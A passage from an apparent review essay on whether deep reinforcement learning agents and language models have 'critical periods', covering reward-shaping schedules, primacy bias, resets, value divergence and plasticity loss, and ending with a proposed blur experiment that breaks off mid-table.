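Their measurements do not support so strong a claim. In LunarLander, the agents with the latest switch had the lowest average sharpness, at 7.5, but agents given dense reward throughout averaged 8.7 and those given sparse reward throughout averaged 9.0, with standard deviations of about 3 to 4. The earliest and middle switches gave averages of 27 and 1,232. The robot arm results show that a flat minimum does not by itself indicate a good policy. The best agents had a sharpness of 0.61, while those trained only on sparse reward, which never succeeded,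 had 0.09. The researchers suggest that the failed agents had received almost no gradients to learn from.

They also plotted the policy loss along two directions in weight space and found that the local minima became shallower after a switch to dense reward. In a simple grid world, the plots looked similar whether the agent learned with PPO or with DQN, a method that learns to predict the value of each action. But weight space has many more than two directions, and the plots do not show whether the shallower minima caused the better performance.

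The evidence for exploration is better, because one experiment varied it directly. In the ViZDoom task with four objects, agents trained with an entropy term, which encourages varied actions. Its weight was 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 before the switch and 0.01 for all agents afterwards. The agents with the highest early weight did best. In the playroom maze, agents trained on sparse reward also took more varied routes than those trained on dense reward.

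Exploration alone was not enough. Agents given extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states did worse than those that moved from sparse to dense reward, and their final scores in LunarLander were well below zero. A robot arm trained only on sparse reward never learned to reach its target, so the early sparse phase probably taught the successful arms little about the goal. It may have filled their replay buffers with varied movements that became useful once the reward was dense.

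The researchers also compare the sparse phase with Edward Tolman's maze experiments. Rats that explored a maze without food before they began to find food at the goal did better from then on than rats that had found food there from the beginning. Tolman inferred that the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze. To look for something similar in the agents, the researchers replayed one fixed route through the playroom maze and recorded the state of the network's memory at each step. The average distance between these states fell faster in agents after they switched to dense reward than in agents that had dense reward throughout.

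They interpret this fall as a sign that the agent's internal representation is converging. But a smaller distance means that the memory is more similar at different points along the route, and a useful map should keep different places distinct. A network that treated every place as the same would have the smallest possible distance. The measurement therefore does not show that the sparse phase gave the agents a map.

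Reduced exploration could also explain why guidance sometimes comes too late. By the time the extra reward begins, an agent's actions may have become so predictable that it never gets close enough to the goal to collect any, even though its network might still be able to learn from that reward. None of the guidance experiments trained early and late networks on the same recorded experience to separate reduced exploration from a reduced ability to learn.

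*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked plasticity in the networks that estimate value for simulated running and walking robots. Plasticity loss was greatest very early in training, and noisy observations made it worse. In the guidance experiments, agents did best when help started only after a period of exploration. If those agents lost plasticity in the same way, it would already have fallen by then, so a peak in plasticity is unlikely to explain the result.

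### Letting a search choose the schedule

A later experiment searched for the best schedule instead of testing a few fixed ones. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on two grid-world tasks that involve keys and locked doors. The total reward was

r = r_task + 0.003 × [a(t) · agency + b(t) · novelty + c(t) · proximity]

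The agency reward is 1 whenever an action changes the agent's position, direction or what it carries. The novelty reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the current state. The proximity reward rises as the agent approaches the goal. The weights a, b and c can change during training. Four evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly keep and vary the most successful candidates, searched for the best way to change the weights.

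Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba also tested a fixed order based on human development, starting with agency in newborns and moving through novelty in infants to heightened sensitivity to reward in adolescents. These are average scores over ten seeds, on the task reward alone:

| Reward schedule | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Agency, then novelty, then proximity | 0.000 | 0.000 |
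| The reverse order | 0.000 | 0.628 |
| All three equal throughout | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Best schedule found by search | 0.744 | 0.902 |

Every schedule the search found began with novelty as the strongest signal, and the best one for each task ended with proximity. This resembles the recommendation to let agents explore first and guide them towards the goal later. Factors other than order also mattered. On KeyCorridor, two of the algorithms found schedules with the same proportions, but their average scores were 0.902 and 0.755. The proportions do not include the overall strength of the extra reward, which could explain some of the difference.

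The advantage over the task reward alone is also modest compared with the variation between seeds, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba reports no significance tests. The search used one of the ten seeds later used to test the schedules, which may have slightly raised their average scores.

The design of the extra rewards may explain the zero scores. They are not potential-based, so an agent can collect the proximity reward by standing near the goal, or the agency reward by turning on the spot. With a weight of 1, about 330 steps of turning would earn 1 point, which is the highest possible reward for completing the task. Completing the task also ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more of the extra reward. An agent might therefore get more total reward by never finishing, whatever the order of the signals.

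## The view that reinforcement learning agents overfit to early experience

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the term "primacy bias" for an agent's tendency to overfit to early experience and then learn less from later experience. They borrowed the term from psychology, where it means that people tend to give the first facts they hear more weight than later ones.

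### Why early experience could count for more

An agent's learning problem changes as it learns, even in a fixed environment. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons. A new agent acts roughly at random and rarely gets far from its starting point, so its first data cover only a small part of the environment. As its policy improves, the expected reward from each state rises, so the correct value estimates change. The training targets also include the agent's own estimates, so the targets keep changing even while the policy stays the same.

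A replay buffer adds an imbalance that is easy to calculate. Suppose that an agent stores every step and, after each new one, trains on a batch of B stored steps drawn at random. When the buffer holds t steps, each of them appears in the batch B/t times on average. By the end of a run of T steps, training has therefore used the step collected at time i about

B × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/T) ≈ B ln(T/i)

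times. In a run of a million steps, that is 6.9B times for a step collected at time 1,000 and 0.69B times for one collected halfway through. The early step counts ten times as much, although it comes from an agent that could do almost nothing.

Many researchers also raise the replay ratio, the number of weight updates per environment step, to learn more from data that are hard to collect. At the start of training, the agent therefore makes many updates using data from very few steps.

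### Overtraining on the first hundred steps

Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case by training a simulated four-legged robot to run with soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and others, the critics, to estimate their value. It normally makes one update per step. In a procedure they call *heavy priming*, the researchers let the agent collect 100 steps, updated it 100,000 times on those steps alone, and then resumed normal training. Almost a million new steps later, the agent had still not recovered.

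In another experiment, the researchers looked for the cause of the failure in a less extreme setting. An agent trained with nine updates per step performed badly on the same task. When the researchers gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights, the new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from it. The guidance studies did not include a comparison of this kind.

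The fresh agent had the same design as the failing one, so a high replay ratio alone does not explain the failure. The fresh agent started with a large and varied store of experience, while the failing agent had made its early updates on a small one. This fits the idea that training heavily on too little data causes the damage.

But neither experiment shows that agents are especially vulnerable at the start of training, because the researchers overtrained them only then and did not measure how much harm the same treatment would do later.

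### Resets and the replay ratio

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically reinitialising some or all of the agent's weights while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, they reset all the networks every 200,000 steps. The table shows scores, out of a maximum of 1,000, on ten simulated movement tasks. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, with ten seeds per task.

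| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Without resets, more updates per step made the agents worse, until they learned almost nothing. With resets, the agents did best at 32 updates per step and still learned at 256. But at the usual rate of one update per step, resets seemed to make the agents worse, although the confidence intervals overlap. The primacy bias in these tasks is therefore mainly a problem when agents are trained with many updates per step.

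Resets also helped agents that learn from images. With DrQ, a method related to SAC, they raised the score on a similar set of tasks from 569 to 762. On 26 Atari games, resetting only the last layer of an agent trained with a method called SPR raised its interquartile mean score from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is the score of a human player. The ordinary mean rose much more, from 0.58 to 0.91, but over half of that gain comes from one game, *Up N Down*, where the score rose from about 8,900 to 60,200. The agents with resets scored lower in eight of the 26 games.

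Further tests showed that agents recover from a reset within a few thousand steps because they keep their stored experience. When the researchers also emptied the replay buffer at each reset, the agents had to learn almost from scratch. Resetting the weights to their original random values worked as well as drawing new ones, so the benefit does not come from replacing bad initial weights. SAC scored lower with weight decay (412) or dropout (219) than with neither (501). None of these results, including the benefit of resets, shows that *early* experience causes the problem, because a reset removes whatever has gone wrong in the weights, whenever it happened.

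### Overfitting or runaway value estimates

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) present the main challenge to the overfitting explanation in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. The agents collected 1,000 random steps, then trained on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. More priming delayed learning, but many of the agents eventually learned. The earlier finding of permanent damage may therefore depend on the task, or on having only 100 steps to train on.

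The value estimates had grown enormously during priming. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no correct estimate can exceed

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Hussing and colleagues conclude that overfitting is not the main problem, because these agents gave values that were far too high even for the steps they had trained on. An agent that had only overfitted would give accurate values for those steps and poor ones elsewhere.

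They trace the growth to actions that the agent has never tried. The training target for a step is the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the action that the current policy would take next. If the buffer does not contain that action, no data can correct its estimate. Suppose that a network estimates the value of one recorded action as q and, because it generalises, the value of the untried next action as cq. A gradient step with learning rate η then changes q to

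q + η(r + γcq − q) = (1 − η(1 − γc))q + ηr

where r is the reward. If γc is below 1, q settles at r/(1 − γc). If γc is above 1, it grows without limit. With γ = 0.99, c = 1.1, no reward and η = 1, each update multiplies q by 1.089, and after 100 updates it is about 5,000 times larger. In normal training the agent would soon try the overvalued action and find out that it is worth little. During priming it never gets the chance.

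Real critics are more complicated than this, but an experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the actor close to the recorded actions, the estimates grew much less. They also found that Adam's momentum, which carries past updates into new ones, probably speeds up the growth.

Their remedy is to divide the output φ of the critic's last hidden layer by its length:

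φ ← φ / ‖φ‖

Normalising the features stops the earlier layers from inflating the value estimates, so only the final layer sets their scale. With normalised features, agents began to learn immediately even after 100,000 priming updates. On a set of 15 movement tasks, agents with normalised features and eight updates per step did about as well on average as agents with resets and 32 updates per step. On much harder tasks with a simulated dog, agents with normalised features learned well, while resets alone were no better than acting at random. A reset can help only if the agent has already collected some useful experience.

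Value divergence is only part of the explanation, because resets still improved the normalised agents at 32 updates per step. Resetting only the actor made up much of the difference, which suggests that some agents had settled on poor behaviour too soon. But the timing of the divergence weakens the case for a special early window. When Hussing and colleagues trained agents on a humanoid running task with 32 updates per step and no priming, the values diverged at arbitrary times, not only near the start. They suggest that divergence depends on how much of the environment the agent's data cover. Early training would then be risky because coverage is usually poorest at that stage.

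### Old features in new tasks

Early experience can also affect how well an agent copes with new situations. To study this without the complications of exploration, Igl and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 epochs. They altered the data for the first 1,000 epochs and used the normal dataset for the rest. One group of networks started with a small part of the dataset and received more each epoch. For another group, all the labels were wrong at first, and the researchers gradually corrected them. For a third, the incorrect labels also changed at random every epoch.

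| Data in the first 1,000 epochs | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Incorrect labels that change every epoch | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Fixed incorrect labels, gradually corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| Gradually growing dataset | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All the networks learned the training pictures almost perfectly, but those first trained on altered data did worse on new pictures, even after 1,500 epochs on normal data. The learning rate was constant, so a falling schedule did not cause the worse results, although the rate was also very low, at 0.0003. The temporary disturbance did lasting harm, but this is not evidence of a critical period, because the disturbance always came first and lasted for 40% of training.

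Igl and colleagues explain the loss by what they call *legacy features*. A network tends to reuse features that are somewhat useful for the new data, even if better ones exist. To test this, they trained networks for 700 epochs on altered data and then for 800 on normal data, varying how much of the first dataset was altered. After the first stage, they measured how useful the features already were by training only a new final layer on the normal data. Networks whose features gave about 30% accuracy ended up almost as good as normal ones, while those whose features gave about 60% ended up clearly worse. If the networks had just become rigid, the ones with the least useful features should have ended up worst.

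The networks' answers on the training pictures were undamaged. A fresh network trained to copy those answers generalised as well as one that had seen normal data throughout. The researchers turned this finding into ITER, a method that periodically replaces an agent's network with a new one trained to imitate it. Unlike the resets of Nikishin and colleagues, ITER does not need a replay buffer.

ITER improved PPO agents in a task with connected rooms, in a box-pushing puzzle and, on average, across six games from ProcGen, a benchmark that tests agents on levels they have not trained on. In the game *Climber*, it raised scores on new levels but not on the training levels, as the explanation predicts. The gain in the room task was larger in layouts with more rooms, which agents probably learn to solve later. These results support the idea that older features hold agents back, but those features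 could come from any earlier stage of training.

### When the critic's loss becomes hard to reverse

*Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that timing matters. The researchers trained agents on movement tasks from images and varied whether training used data augmentation, in this case small alterations to the images. They measured plasticity indirectly, by the share of a network's units that are active. Augmentation had little effect on this share in the actor or the image-processing layers, but raised it in the critic almost to the level of a new network.

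Ma and colleagues then switched data augmentation on or off partway through training. Agents that had augmentation at the start and lost it later learned as well as those that kept it. Agents that started without it and received it only after the critic had lost much of its plasticity did not recover. They call the early loss of plasticity catastrophic and the later loss benign. The critic's plasticity still declines late in training, but by then the agent has nearly solved its only task.

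This is close to a critical period as defined here, since an early lack of augmentation did harm that later normal training did not repair. However, agents in the late group lost augmentation permanently, so the experiment, unlike Olson and Freeman's with kittens, does not compare interruptions of equal length at different ages.

The damage could also be reversed by other means. In one task, the researchers withheld augmentation for a million steps, then restored it while applying *plasticity injection* to the critic. This method freezes the critic's current output layers and adds two new sets of layers whose outputs cancel at first, only one of which can learn. It preserves the agent's knowledge while adding fresh weights to learn with. Performance improved markedly, but injecting new weights into the actor had no such effect. The agent therefore already had, or could collect, the experience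 it needed, and the main obstacle was the critic's old weights.

Augmentation also helped agents recover from heavy priming if it began right after the priming, at least in tests with 100,000 updates on the first 2,000 steps. So a long stretch of failed learning may be harder to undo than a short burst of overtraining, even if both come early.

Ma and colleagues used their findings to choose the replay ratio. They started with one update for every two steps and switched to two updates per step once the share of active units in the critic had stopped changing much. After 2 million steps on a four-legged running task, agents that switched scored 784, compared with 579 for those that kept the low ratio, 417 for those that used the high ratio throughout, and 511 for those that used the high ratio with resets. On two other running tasks, switching worked about as well as resets. Across 17 Atari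 games, switching raised the average from 42% of human performance with the low ratio to 56%.

On the four-legged task, the switch came between 550,000 and 1.2 million steps, depending on the seed. The "early" stage therefore lasted about a quarter to three fifths of training, much longer than the first hundred or thousand steps that agents are overtrained on in the priming experiments. A group that started with the high ratio and changed to the low one would show how much of the benefit depends on the order.

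A more recent study separates the age of the network from the amount of experience the agent has. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* measures plasticity by shifting a critic's current predictions by random amounts and training it for a fixed number of updates to match the shifted values. The score is

P = (L_before − L_after) / L_before

where L_before and L_after are the errors before and after those updates. A critic that can remove all of the error scores 1, and one that can remove none scores 0.

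After each reset, the new critic lost some plasticity again, but less than after the previous reset. With resets alone, the loss eventually became negligible. If youth itself made a network vulnerable, each fresh critic should have suffered as much as the first. That later ones suffered less suggests that the early danger lies in the small and poor set of data that a new agent has to train on. (The evidence comes from two tasks with noisy observations and five seeds, and agents that also used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, kept losing some plasticity after every reset.)

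The same experiments partly support Hussing and colleagues. On the four-legged task with strong noise, value estimates diverged in agents without resets, and training did not recover. The researchers consider this instability more dangerous than overfitting to early samples, which tended to lower performance only gradually.

### Steady decline

An agent can also lose plasticity throughout training, without an early window. The loss then depends on how long the agent has trained and how often its task has changed, so protecting it only at the start would not be enough.

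Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this directly. They saved copies of agents at different points in training on Atari games and trained each copy to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network. They scored the copies by the error that remained,

C = E[(g(x) − f(x))²]

where f is the random network, g is the agent's network after 50,000 updates on the new target, and the inputs x come from the agent's replay buffer. A higher C means that the network has become worse at learning something new. With all three training methods they tried, later copies did modestly worse on average in most games.

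In a simpler version of the experiment, the researchers trained networks on 30 random targets in a row, using 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Small networks became steadily worse at learning the next target, whereas networks with about a million weights became better. A succession of tasks therefore does not necessarily reduce plasticity if the network has spare capacity.

Sparse reward caused a more severe problem, which Lyle and colleagues call representation collapse. In games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, some agents' networks came to respond to almost every state in the same way. Collapse prevents learning but need not be permanent. One agent recovered from it in a sparse-reward version of *Pong* and then solved the game. Lyle and colleagues also added a penalty that kept some outputs tied to the network's initial features. The penalty slowed learning in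 a few games, but with it agents made progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* even with a very simple exploration method. Some failures that look like poor exploration may therefore be failures to learn.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), another early report of decline, found that two standard methods, DQN and Rainbow, could not keep learning well when agents faced a succession of tasks. It also found that changing the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, reduced the problem.

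The most extensive evidence comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained image networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, each requiring the network to distinguish two kinds of object. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a network without hidden layers, or worse. The tasks were similarly difficult, so the drop reflects a loss of the ability to learn.

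They then trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, the agents did well until the first change and got worse after that. When the friction stayed the same, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, and by 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. The results are averages over 30 runs.

Early overfitting is unlikely to explain this collapse. The agents had learned to walk before they failed, and PPO does not keep old experience in a replay buffer, so later updates could not reuse their early experience. Most of the networks' units had become inactive, and the weights had kept growing. The collapse would not have been visible in an experiment that ended at 3 million steps.

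The remedies also work throughout training. Dohare and colleagues' *continual backpropagation* reinitialises a tiny fraction of little-used units at every update. Together with slight weight decay, it kept the ant walking, and on the image tasks it preserved plasticity for as long as training ran. Weight decay alone often helped too, but dropout and normalisation made the loss of plasticity worse on the image tasks. Nikishin and colleagues had found that weight decay did not help against heavy priming, while normalisation did work for the agents of Hussing and colleagues. Since a treatment that works against one kind of loss can fail against another, the losses probably do not all have the same cause.

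An agent can be vulnerable early in training and also lose plasticity gradually later. Ma and colleagues saw the critic's plasticity fall at first, recover and then slowly decline. The late decline did no harm to an agent that had 2 million steps to learn a single task, but Dohare and colleagues trained for up to 25 times as long. Whether the late decline is harmful depends on how much the agent still has to learn.

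### Language models

Since 2025, researchers have looked for similar effects in large language models, which are pretrained on huge amounts of text and then often trained further by reinforcement learning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, repeated the priming experiment with a Llama model of about 3 billion weights. They updated it 200 times on one small batch of mathematics problems, then trained it normally on the remaining data. Its mathematical performance stayed below that of a model trained without priming.

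The normal training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers and is only loosely a form of reinforcement learning. The model had only one round of this training to recover. The result shows that damage from a burst of overtraining can outlast a typical fine-tuning run, but a longer run might have repaired it.

Liu and colleagues also adapted resets to language models. Replacing the weights with random ones would destroy everything the model had learned in pretraining, so they move them part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning:

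θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_init

Here θ is the current weights, θ_init is the weights before fine-tuning, and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the current weights that remains. With these partial resets, the researchers could train on each batch three to five times instead of once, and report better results in mathematics and general reasoning. But their method also mixes old data with new and combines two loss functions, so the gain does not measure the effect of resets alone.

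In many recent models, the reward comes from a program that checks whether an answer is correct, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. They often measure this by Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If p is the chance of success on one attempt,

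Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 50% to 95% and lowers it on another from 10% to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 30% to 47.5%. But its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 20 attempts falls from about 94% to 50%, because it can no longer solve the second problem.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes such losses to models generating their own training data. A model earns reward mostly on problems it can already solve, so training strengthens those solutions most, which can make it worse at other problems. A poor start reinforces itself here much as it does in an agent that explores too little.

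In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) treat pretraining itself as the early experience. They first studied a small network that classifies handwritten digits. During pretraining, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Pass@k fell in pretrained networks but not in networks that started from random weights. Training mainly on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but later the networks forgot the common ones.

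The networks took longer to learn the rare digits when the pretraining data was more unequal. But they eventually learned the training examples perfectly, so this is a delay rather than the permanent loss that a critical period requires.

In language models, Nguyen and colleagues found that RLVR barely changes the internal features. They could predict a trained model's outputs well from a linear approximation around the pretrained weights θ₀:

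f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

A network that stays within the range of this approximation mostly reweights features it already has. The researchers argue that this is why training on a mixture of problems helps most with the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend what the models could solve, but if it went on too long, they forgot how to solve some of the easy ones. Small updates would also keep a model close to its starting point, so the result does not by itself show that pretraining has made the model rigid.

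Neither study of RLVR establishes that RLVR's own first updates limit what later updates can achieve. Researchers could test this by overtraining copies of a model for the same number of updates, each at a different point in an RLVR run, and then giving every copy equal time to recover. Liu and colleagues overtrained theirs only at the start.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that GPT-type models lose plasticity during pretraining even when the mixture of training text stays the same. Larger models also lose it, but later, often after much more text. Inactive units and growing weights accompany the decline, as they did in the walking-ant experiment.

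*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that when models with up to about a billion weights were trained on different kinds of data one after another, the early data lastingly reduced how well they could fit the late data. Larger models suffered less, apparently because they could fit the late data without changing the weights they used for the early data. Mixing some of the late data into early training also helped.

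## Whether the image and reinforcement learning experiments test the same thing

Researchers have used the term "critical period" for the effects of blurred pictures and of delayed rewards, and overtrained agents show similar early damage. Whether these results support one another depends on how alike the experiments are. The blur experiment of Achille and colleagues is the natural standard because it follows the kitten experiments most closely. It gives four criteria: the disturbance is temporary, every network then gets the same amount of normal training, some harm remains at the end, and a disturbance of the same length does less harm if it comes later.

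The last two criteria concern deficit sensitivity, which is the rise in final test error caused by a deficit. This rise must stay well above zero for some early deficits, no matter how long normal training continues, and be close to zero for late ones.

| Experiment | Temporary disturbance | Equal normal training afterwards | Lasting loss | Less harm from a later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pictures | Yes | Yes in epochs, but usually at a falling learning rate | Yes | Yes, after a peak near epoch 30 |
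| Movement penalty for a robot arm | No, the penalty stays | No, late groups have less time with it | Untested | Untested |
| Extra reward in ViZDoom | No, the reward stays | Yes, in guided time | Untested | Untested |
| Heavy priming | Yes | Yes | Yes on one task, for almost a million steps | Untested |

Heavy priming comes closest to the image experiment. Nikishin and colleagues made a burst of 100,000 updates on an agent's first 100 steps of experience. The experiment lacks only a comparison with the same burst later in training.

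The guidance experiments fit less well. If the absence of guidance is the deficit, it always begins at step 0 and only its end varies, so these experiments can't show whether a deficit of fixed length does less harm when it comes later. Agents guided from the beginning would have no deficit and should do best, as the networks trained only on sharp pictures did. But in both the robot arm and ViZDoom experiments, they did worse on average than agents whose guidance started somewhat later, so an early period without guidance often seems to help, while early blur is harmful.

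The image and guidance experiments both produce a curve with a hump, but they are less alike than they look. The hump marks when a disturbance does the most harm in the image experiment, and when starting guidance helps the most in the guidance experiments.

### The fastest start time

*On the Importance of Critical Period in Multi-stage Reinforcement Learning* defines the critical period as the schedule of reward changes that trains an agent fastest. Some schedule must always be fastest, so finding it does not show that plasticity fell afterwards, or even that timing matters. If four start times were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, one of the two middle times would score best in half of all experiments.

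The definition also counts updates from the beginning of training, including those made before guidance starts. For a single start time t₁, the total is

L(t₁) = t₁ + G(t₁)

where G(t₁) is the number of guided updates the agent still needs. Suppose that G is the same for every start after a short period of exploration. The agent then learns from guidance equally well at all those times, but L still rises by one update for every update of delay. The fastest schedule is the one that starts guidance as soon as the agent has explored enough.

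G is more informative. If agents that start late need more guided updates than agents that start early, something about them has changed for the worse. Measuring G requires training each group until it reaches a fixed level of performance, instead of stopping all groups at the same step.

### A best time without any loss of plasticity

A limited training budget alone can create such a window. Suppose an agent needs 1 million steps of free exploration and then 4 million guided steps, and guidance from the start prevents it from exploring. Its ability to learn from guidance never changes, but the experimenter stops training after 6 million steps.

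| Guidance starts at step | Guided steps before training stops | Step at which the agent would succeed | Result at 6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 million | Never | Failure |
| 1 million | 5 million | 5 million | Success |
| 2 million | 4 million | 6 million | Success |
| 3 million | 3 million | 7 million | Failure |
| 4 million | 2 million | 8 million | Failure |

Starts at 1 or 2 million steps succeed, while earlier and later starts fail, which looks like a critical period. With a budget of 8 million steps, the later starts would also succeed, and only the start at 0 would still fail, because the agent never explored.

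The robot arms of de Kleijn and colleagues did badly when the movement penalty came late, possibly because the late group had less time to train with it.

The default settings of the training software may have added to this disadvantage. De Kleijn and colleagues used the default values of ML-Agents, a software package for the Unity game engine. In Unity's *Training Configuration File*, which documents a later version of the package, the default learning rate for PPO falls in a straight line to zero at the end of training. If the same default applied and training ended at step T, the learning rates left after a start at step t would add up to

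η₀ (T − t)² / 2T

where η₀ is the initial rate. With T at 6 million, the arms penalised from step 2 million would have had 71% as many penalised steps as those penalised from step 400,000, but only 51% as much learning by this measure. The image networks with a falling learning rate had the same problem after a long blur.

If the learning rate fell during training, stable performance at the end would also not show that the late group had finished learning. Performance levels off when the rate is close to zero, even if an agent has more to learn.

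A shortage of guided time cannot explain every failure of agents whose guidance began late. In the 2021 experiment with a simulated toddler, every agent received 2 million frames of guidance, regardless of when it began. In ViZDoom, the agents whose guidance began last also trained the longest, yet they failed completely on level 2, possibly by chance.

The budget example also doesn't fit the experiments on switching from sparse to dense reward. Later switches left less time with dense reward, but the latest one tested was often the best. Perhaps those agents needed more exploration than the earlier switches allowed.

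### Fixed habits

Supporters of the guidance view can reasonably reply that, in practice, training time is always limited. In the example above, someone with 6 million training steps does need to start guidance by step 2 million, whether a later start would fail because the network has lost plasticity or because time runs out.

They can also argue that late starters differ from early ones. De Kleijn and colleagues write that agents penalised late had become "too set in their ways" to adjust. This can happen even if an agent's network could still learn, because the agent may almost never reach the new reward. Suppose an agent has to make five unusual moves in a row to reach it. If it makes each move with probability 0.5, it succeeds in one attempt in 32. After longer training on its old strategy, the probability of each move might be 0.05, and it then succeeds in one attempt in 3.2 million.

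A habit of this kind would still produce a critical period if it lasted through long normal training. The argument is strongest for ViZDoom, where an agent has to come near the goal to collect the extra reward. It is weaker for the robot arm, which encounters the penalty every time it moves. The arm might still fail to discover a way of reaching the targets that incurs less penalty.

Software settings can create such habits too. PPO usually includes a bonus for varied actions. In Unity's defaults, this bonus and the limit on how far one update can change the policy also fall to zero by the end of training. An agent that receives new rewards late would then have less encouragement to explore and less freedom to change its policy, even if age had no effect on its network. Holding these settings constant would show how much of the rigidity remains.

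### Blurring what an agent sees

The most direct way to link the two lines of work would be to blur or mask an agent's observations early in training, restore them, and test for a lasting drop in performance. I know of no experiment that does this, though one may exist under another name.

Igl and colleagues tested early disturbances on an image classifier instead of an agent because changing an agent's training can also change how it explores and leave it learning from data that its current policy would not collect. A later loss in performance could then have several causes. Blurring an agent's view could have the same effects. An agent that cannot see a distant door may never go through it, and would then miss the experience of the next room as well as the fine detail in its images.

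The closest experiment on agents is by Ma and colleagues, who withheld data augmentation early in training and found that adding it later did not restore learning. But withholding augmentation removed only a training aid, and the agents' observations were clear throughout.

Blur left the image classifiers without filters for fine detail, but the main damage to Ma and colleagues' agents seems to have been in a different part of the network, the part that estimates value. To check whether poor visual features held the agents back, they replaced the image-processing layers with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and froze its weights. Agents with augmentation still learned much better than agents without it, although training could not change the visual features of either group. Injecting fresh weights into the critic, which estimates value, also helped.

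They attribute this damage to the critic's training targets, which change quickly early in training and are often far from the true values. An image classifier doesn't have this problem because its labels are fixed and correct. Early damage can therefore have different causes in agents and image networks, even if it is lasting in both.

The two-input networks of Kleinman and colleagues suggest another test. An experimenter could give an agent a camera and a distance sensor, blur only the camera for a time, and later check how much the agent's actions depend on each. Reward alone might not reveal impaired use of the camera, because the agent could succeed by relying on the distance sensor. The published experiment used classifiers, so it is unknown whether agents would ignore the camera once its image was sharp again.

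### An experiment that could separate the views

A better test could start from a task that an agent solves from camera images. The experimenter would blur the images for a fixed number of steps k, begin the blur at a different step t in each group, and then give every group N steps with sharp images. Groups with a later blur also have more sharp training before it, so each needs its own control. If R is the agent's average reward, the loss is

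loss(t) = R₀(t + N) − R(t, k, N)

where R₀(t + N) is the reward of an undisturbed agent after t + N steps, and R(t, k, N) is the reward of the disturbed agent after t sharp steps, k blurred ones and N more sharp ones. Repeating the measurement with larger values of N would show whether the loss lasts or only takes longer to repair.

The learning rate and exploration settings should stay constant in the basic version. Weight decay should be the same in every group, because Achille and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made the critical period of image networks longer and less sharp. Final scores on sharp and degraded images would be useful, since *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* argues that a period of poor vision followed by improvement may be necessary for robust features.

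A replay buffer can prolong the deficit, because the agent may keep training on old blurred images after the blur ends. If the blur covers the first million steps and the buffer keeps everything, half of the stored images are blurred after 1 million sharp steps, and a quarter are after 3 million. In the experiments of Nikishin and colleagues, SAC agents kept every step, while DrQ agents kept only the latest 100,000. The experimenter could avoid the problem by saving a sharp copy of every image and using only those copies once the blur ends.

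The next comparison would separate the blur's effect on the network from its effect on the experience the agent collects. In one version, each agent continues to gather its own data after the blur. In the other, networks previously trained with and without blur learn from the same recording of a skilled agent. Training them to imitate the recorded actions would be safest, because Igl and colleagues point out that even reinforcement learning methods designed to use old data need data close to what the current policy would collect. A drop in performance that appears only with self-collected data would suggest that exploration is the cause.

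Finally, some agents would get a learning-rate restart when the blur ends and others a reset of their weights with the buffer kept. The restart needs a version of the experiment with a falling learning rate, since a constant one leaves nothing to restore. The main views lead to different predictions:

| Proposed cause of the loss | When blur does most harm | Same recorded data | Learning-rate restart | Reset with the buffer kept |
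|---|---|---|---|---|
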